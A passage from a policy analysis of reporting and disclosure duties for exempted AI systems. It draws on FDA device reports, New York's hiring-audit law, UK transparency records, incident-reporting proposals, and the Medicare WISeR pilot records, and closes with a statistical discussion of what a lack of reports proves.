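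Some reports also describe something other than a device failure. The database has two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. One user had put an expired strip in the monitor. In another case, a heart analysis service missed a problem in a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company filed it as an injury, then traced the error to one of its own analysts. Babic and colleagues think the companies with the most reports may simply be the most diligent, which would make the count a poor guide to danger. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, both describing a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

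Perfect compliance would not solve the hardest problem, which is that the system records events that happen to one patient, while many AI failures are visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong. But an 80% chance of illness leaves a 20% chance of health, so the result for any one of the 70 healthy patients doesn't look like a malfunction, and no doctor would have a reason to report it.

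The same goes for a tool that slowly gets worse as a hospital's patients change, or one that makes more mistakes for older people than for younger ones. If a triage program is so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, they will probably not report that either. The reporting categories do not help much. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports up to August 2024 into 27 broad types of device problem, with a single type for software that covers both ordinary programs and AI systems.

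Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. They also point to ONC's label for clinical AI, since withdrawn, as a model for the FDA.

### Who would notice a missing report?

| Rule | Who checks | Can an outsider see that something is missing? | What silence costs | Record |
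|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | The city, mainly after a complaint | No, because the employer may not be covered | Up to $1,500 a day, but the city rarely acts | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit |
| US federal inventory | OMB, and GAO from time to time | Yes for a whole agency, seldom for one system | No fine | 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in 2025 |
| UK transparency records | The government's own digital service | Only if someone already knows of the tool | No stated penalty | From about six records to at least 125 in under two years |
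| Harm reports for AI devices | The FDA, with little oversight of the reports | No, because there may have been no harm | FDA enforcement | 943 reports in 14 years, most from a few products |

The size of the penalty does not explain the differences in this table. New York has a daily fine but few disclosures, while the UK has no stated penalty and the steepest rise in disclosures. The comparison is unfair to New York in one respect, because a minister can give orders to a department but a city cannot give them to a private company. Publishing is also less risky for a department. A record of how a ministry sorts its letters does not embarrass anyone, whereas an employer that published a low impact ratio would be giving evidence to the applicants it rejected. Supplement makers were similarly willing to print a disclaimer that did not reduce their sales.

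The UK had a list of the tools its departments used and a deadline for publishing records on them, so officials could count the missing records. Utah can do the same with Doctronic, because one known company must report every month. New York has neither a list of the employers that use hiring tools nor a date by which each must report. The FDA has a list of devices, but a report is due only when something goes wrong. Periodic reports would let it tell whether a device was safe or its manufacturer had failed to report a problem.

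Some omissions from the federal AI inventory are easier to notice than others. Outsiders noticed at once when the Departments of Transportation and Education were missing from the 2024 list, because both are well known. A single missing system, like the facial recognition that Customs and Border Protection left out, is much harder to spot.

The students found that a few New York employers had addressed this problem voluntarily by stating on their websites that they did not use automated tools in hiring, which was more informative to applicants than no statement. Others stated only that they did not rely solely on such tools. Those employers could still be covered by the law, which also applies when a tool counts for more than any other factor. Such a statement might reassure an applicant, but it would also be a good starting point for an investigator.

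## Which minimum duties should stay, and how should they be designed?

Officials can spot a missing report if they know who owes one and when it is due. Most recent proposals for AI reporting focus instead on which harmful events a company should have to report. Many cover frontier models or systems the law already treats as high-risk, so they would miss many exempted systems.

### What the published proposals would require

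Researchers broadly agree that companies should report the most serious harm quickly, but they disagree about lesser events. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) would begin with a mandatory duty for a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and leave the rest to voluntary reports. They worry that broader criteria would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. In *AI Incidents*, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a standard format for mandatory reports and an independent agency to investigate them. It also wants voluntary reports and reports from ordinary citizens. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), CSET's researchers would require companies to report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses.

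*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the EU AI Act's reporting duty to incidents of all types, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that frontier AI providers notify a government agency of incidents. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists suggested a confidential national reporting channel, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that companies, researchers and the public could use.

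Only one of these proposals centres on a register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes a plan by the researcher Lorenz for a German national register that would include systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. Lorenz would list only systems already in use, because only a quarter of the entries on MaKI, an existing German list, were operational.

| Proposal | What companies would do | Lesser incidents and near misses | Would it bind the company behind an exempted system? |
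|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz's register, in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* | Enter each deployed system in a register | Not its subject | Yes, even below the high-risk threshold |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Report severe events | Voluntary | Usually not, because the duty falls on core AI developers |
| CSET | Report incidents in a standard format | Mandatory | Possibly, depending on which companies the law names |
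| *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* | Report incidents of all types under the AI Act | Mandatory for lesser incidents | Not if the provider has used Article 6(3) |
| *AIs' threat to national security* | Notify a government agency | Depends on its definition of an incident | Only if the company provides frontier AI |
| Federation of American Scientists | Use a confidential channel | Same channel | No, though anyone could report on the system |

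Gailmard and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic have endorsed "risk-based" regulation, but that it is unclear how this would work in practice.

Existing law has a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the provisions it mapped were in binding law. Reporting duties generally ran through channels that governments had set up under older rules for other purposes, so they applied only to the companies those rules covered. An exemption often removes a company from such a channel.

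Gailmard and colleagues want AI reports to go through existing systems where possible, such as the FDA's MedWatch for medical AI. This would avoid the fragmented reporting found in US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But the mandatory part of the FDA's system does not apply to software that Congress has excluded from the device rules. A legislature could fix this by adding one sentence to the exemption that requires the company to keep using the existing incident form, so officials would not have to design a new one.

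### What each duty can reveal

The six kinds of surviving duty differ a lot in cost. The cheap ones are usually the easiest to check, but they are less likely to show that a system should never have been exempted.

| Duty | Cost to the company | Main readers | How easily can officials check it? | Can it reveal a wrong exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Very low | Regulators, buyers, researchers | Easily, if they find a product on sale with no entry | Only if the stated purpose does not fit the exemption |
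| User notice | Low | The person affected | Easily, by using the product | Rarely, though it makes complaints possible |
| Documentation for the buyer | Moderate, and higher if it requires new tests | Hospitals, employers, lenders | They can see that it exists but not that it is accurate | Sometimes, for example if the developer never tested the tool on older patients |
| Incident report | Low in a quiet year, apart from monitoring | Regulators | With difficulty, because a company may have had no incidents | Yes, if someone notices the harm and connects it to the system |
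| Periodic report | Moderate, and recurring | Regulators, researchers | A missing report is obvious, but accuracy needs an audit | Yes, including harm that shows up only across many people |
| Exit report | Moderate, once | Regulators, later applicants | A missing report is obvious, but the company may no longer need anything from the regulator | Yes, but too late for people in the trial |

Periodic reports have the broadest reach, but only if they break the totals down by the right groups and officials have time to read them.

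### Four possible packages

Relying on liability alone is the cheapest option, and the case for it is better than it may seem. A court makes a company pay for the harm it caused, whereas a reporting rule also costs companies that have harmed nobody. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful even when no official would read its reports. Wei and Heim note that adding a reporting duty may even lead companies to keep fewer records.

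Lawsuits often end without the public learning what went wrong. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers who used confidential settlements and broad protective orders to hide product defects, so a victim could be paid without the next buyer learning of the danger. A victim also has to know that an AI system was involved. So even a liability regime needs to require user notices and company logs. Liability works much better for a system whose mistakes are obvious to the person harmed, such as a delivery robot that runs over someone's foot, than for a program that advises a doctor.

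A register entry alone costs very little and gives officials a list. If a problem emerges in one product, they can write to the makers of similar ones, as the FDA could with antibody tests but not with tara flour. The list also lets them add other duties later. For a tool like SortCV, whose worst mistake is probably a lost job application, an entry may be enough. But it contains no information about harm, so officials would still depend on complaints and journalists.

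Incident reports give the regulator some of the information that the company has. Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting also reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. But incident reports miss harm that nobody recognises as an incident.

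The full set of duties, including periodic and exit reports, makes the most sense when a government grants an exemption in order to learn from it. In that case, the company has also agreed to the terms in return for relief. The full set can also reveal discrimination and other errors that are visible only in group figures. Its drawback is the cost to both the regulator and the company.

For companies that assess themselves, a better minimum than any of the four packages would be a register entry, reports of serious incidents and a very short annual return stating the number of uses and incidents, including zero. Many software companies already count uses to bill customers or maintain their systems. If the return took a day of staff time, it would cost a few hundred dollars. In the earlier break-even example, reporting was worth $6,000 per system even when only one system in 500 was harmful,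 provided that firms reported and officials acted in 30% of harmful cases.

Two other duties depend on the product. A user notice is worth keeping whenever someone could contest a decision that the system helped to make, and buyer documentation is worth keeping when a professional must judge the system's advice. Companies that ask for an individual exemption, through a sandbox or a no-action letter, can reasonably accept the full set of duties.

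### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline can run from the event or from the moment the company discovers it. An invented case shows the difference. A dosing program recommends too much of a drug, and a patient collapses on 3 March. The hospital complains on 10 May to the firm that sold it the program, which forwards the complaint to the developer on 2 June. With a 15-day deadline:

| The clock starts with... | Report due | Problem |
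|---|---|---|
| the event | 18 March | The developer could not have known |
| the developer's discovery | 17 June | The developer gains from a slow seller and a poor complaints system |
| the first complaint to the developer or its seller | 25 May | The developer must make its sellers forward complaints quickly |

The last rule is the best of the three because people seldom report problems to the manufacturer. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. Automated monitoring would not make up for the missing reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

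The form should also include the date of the event and the date the company discovered it, as the European Commission's draft template does. Regulators could then see which companies take months to discover problems and ask why, as NHTSA had to do with Tesla.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are usually shorter when the harm is worse. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Act gives a provider of a high-risk system two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Wei and Heim suggest that a company should send a short report soon after discovering a severe incident and add the details later. That seems sensible, since a company may need weeks to work out what its software did. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that hard questions, such as how many users the incident harmed, could be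 optional at first or left to a follow-up report.

The definition of a reportable incident probably matters more than the deadline. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to the same study that Wei and Heim cite on identity theft. A definition based on outcomes, such as a death, a hospital stay or the wrongful loss of a benefit, gives companies less room to avoid reporting than one based on whether the software "malfunctioned".

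Small errors need a different trigger for reporting. Schwab and colleagues describe a comparison of California's SB 53 with the AI Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. If a program gives 300 people slightly too much of a drug, it may not make any of them seriously ill, but the regulator would want to know. A rule could require a report after, say, five similar complaints in three months.

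Near misses are useful but too numerous to report one by one. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. For AI that advises a professional, an exempted company could instead report how often users overrode the advice, if the software records it. This measure is imperfect because a hurried doctor overrides less often than a careful one, but a sudden rise would be a good reason for the regulator to contact the company.

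### Small firms

Most laws that exempt small firms define them by revenue or staff numbers. For exempted systems, the number of people affected is a better measure, because a tiny company's software can run in a hundred hospitals. Gailmard and colleagues also mention scaling duties to a company's technical sophistication and its access to the model's output. Access matters when a start-up builds a product on another company's model and can't see why the model gave a particular answer, though the start-up can still report what happened to the customer.

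Every exempted company could register and report serious incidents. Detailed periodic reports could start at, for example, 1,000 uses a year, because smaller totals would reveal little. A company might split one product into several to stay under the threshold, so the regulator should add up the uses of all versions of the same system.

### Protection for people who report

The usual model for protecting people who report safety problems is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation staff send it reports of hazards and mistakes, and NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim.

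A voluntary scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation probably would not work for exempted AI companies. The US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim also point out that AI companies compete harder over information than airlines do, and that aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

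They also warn that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who expect punishment stop volunteering information. That is a good reason to have two channels. The company would have to report to its regulator under its own name and face a penalty if it didn't. Doctors, employees and customers could report voluntarily to a body with no power to punish them. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers could not obtain them for lawsuits.

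Companies will want the same protection for their mandatory reports. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly and there was no wilful negligence or misconduct. Such protection is compatible with a duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how European aviation already requires reports while treating reporters non-punitively and removing identifying details.

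The protection should cover the act of reporting but not the harm. A patient could still sue over an overdose and obtain the company's logs and her own medical records, but her lawyer could not present the report as an admission of fault. The company would have less reason to stay silent, and the patient would be no worse off than if it had said nothing.

Anonymity has limits in a small market. If only one company in a state has an AI that renews psychiatric prescriptions, removing its name from a report doesn't hide its identity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard reports use categories instead of free text, and that each category be broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. This rule is good for protecting patients and employees, but the company's name should normally be public because it asked for or claimed the exemption.

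### Expiry dates and automatic loss

An expiry date on an exemption gives a company a reason to keep reporting, because it will soon need something from the regulator again. Crowdfunded companies, by contrast, often stop filing once they have their money. Where an exemption has no time limit, the register entry could expire unless the company confirmed it each year with its annual return. This would remove entries for discontinued products.

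Gailmard and colleagues also recommend expiry dates and regular reviews for reporting mandates, since a list of reportable events may become outdated. A review could reduce the duties for a system with a long, well-documented record of safe use. But if a duty lapses because the legislature is busy, companies that caused harm also benefit. It would be safer for the exemption and its reporting duties to expire together, so that both sides have a reason to revisit the question.

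If a company fails to report, it could lose its exemption automatically. No official would then have to decide that the matter is worth pursuing, the point at which enforcement often stops. But this can be harsh. A clinic might lose a program its patients depend on because someone at the developer was on holiday and missed a report, and the regulator might then be tempted to overlook the breach.

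Automatic steps of increasing severity would be more credible. The periods here are only illustrative:

| Time after the deadline | Automatic consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 day | The public register marks the return as overdue |
| 30 days | The company may not take on new customers under the exemption |
| 90 days | The exemption ends, with time for existing users to switch |

The company could stop the process at any point by filing. Only a failure to file should start it, because a company that could lose its exemption for reporting a death would have a reason not to report. A regulator may still have to pause a dangerous system after a report, as in Utah's newer pilots, but it can restore the exemption once the company has fixed the problem.

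These steps work best when an exemption depends on a regulator's continuing permission. If the exemption is set by statute, like the US exclusion for clinical decision support, the legislature would have to add them. They also would not work against a company that never registered, where a fine is the better tool.

### Who gets to see the reports?

The records of WISeR, the Medicare pilot in which AI vendors review requests for treatment, show what happens when reports reach the government and go no further. WISeR is not an exemption, since Medicare hired the vendors and could demand information from them under their contracts. But reports can also stop at the government in a sandbox, where a company reports to an office that doesn't have to publish much.

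The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), supervised the vendors fairly closely. According to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, it wrote to four of the six between January and March 2026:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February. Some were 23 days old, although the limit was three days.
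- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had not opened its online portal by 5 February, a date that CMS had already extended. CMS threatened to withhold payments.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS wrote on 27 February.
- Virtix Health, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued for the records in March and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages on 27 October. The letter to Genzeon thus became public almost nine months after CMS sent it. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that members of Congress were also asking for more data.

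The first batch of records contained figures that any participant in such a pilot could have published monthly. According to EFF, two vendors had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. The records also showed a weakness in the safeguards. CMS had told the public it tied vendors' pay to quality scores, but a low score reduced the payment rate by only 5–10%.

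Hanson points out that the letters do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. In their replies, Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes, while Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. Publishing the replies with the letters was fairer to the companies than publishing the letters alone.

A lawsuit is a poor way to inform the public, even when it succeeds, because it takes months and requires an organisation with lawyers and an interest in the subject. It also works only for records that an agency holds, so it cannot uncover a company's self-assessment if the company never sent it to the regulator.

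A better rule would have the regulator publish on a schedule. It could post each company's annual totals and, within about 60 days, any formal demand for a correction along with the company's reply. Individual incident accounts could stay confidential, apart from their category and date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a related test in its scorecard for incident reporting, namely whether official records of specific AI incidents have appeared since 2024. Agencies may object that publication will make their letters more cautious. Some letters probably would be, but the delay gives an agency and a company time to settle a minor problem before publication.

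Totals also need a short explanation. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before launch that its software was unfinished and that the company would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Anyone who saw only the approval rate for that period might have thought that the AI approved requests readily, when it was not making the decisions.

### What silence proves

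Suppose a company reports no serious incidents. This is weak evidence if few people have used the system, and statisticians have a simple way to say how weak. If the true rate of serious events is p, and each use is independent, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 500 uses without a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%.

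The calculation assumes that the company reports every event. If it reports only one in ten, the rule applies only to the rate of reported events, and the upper bound on the true rate is ten times higher, or 6% after 500 uses.

| Uses with no reported serious event | Upper bound if companies report every event | Upper bound if they report one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6% |
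| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 0.06% |

The first two rows match the stages of Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah, which has 100 patients and then 500. A clean record at the end of either stage would be weak evidence about rare side effects, although the physicians reviewing the prescriptions should catch many of the errors that patients miss. The bound also applies only to people like those in the trial, so a company that tests its program on healthy 30-year-olds learns little about its effect on 80-year-olds.

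The earlier example of a dosing program shows that a lack of reports can mislead a regulator even when a system is used many times. The program injured 100 of its 50,000 patients in a year, or 0.2%. If one injury in ten led to a report, the regulator would expect ten reports and would almost certainly receive at least one. If only one in 100 did, the regulator would expect one report and have about a 37% chance of receiving none.

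The regulator does not know the reporting rate, so it can't tell which of these cases it is in. Without the number of uses, it cannot calculate a bound, so the annual return matters even when there are no incidents.

Asking people directly reduces the uncertainty with fewer uses than waiting for reports. Doctronic's agreement, for instance, does not require the company to contact patients after a renewal. If the company phoned 500 randomly chosen patients, reached all of them and found no serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 0.6%. If it relied on reports alone and only one event in ten was reported, it would need 5,000 uses with no reported serious harm to get the same bound. Some patients won't answer, and those in hospital are among the least likely to, so the company should also report how many it failed to reach.
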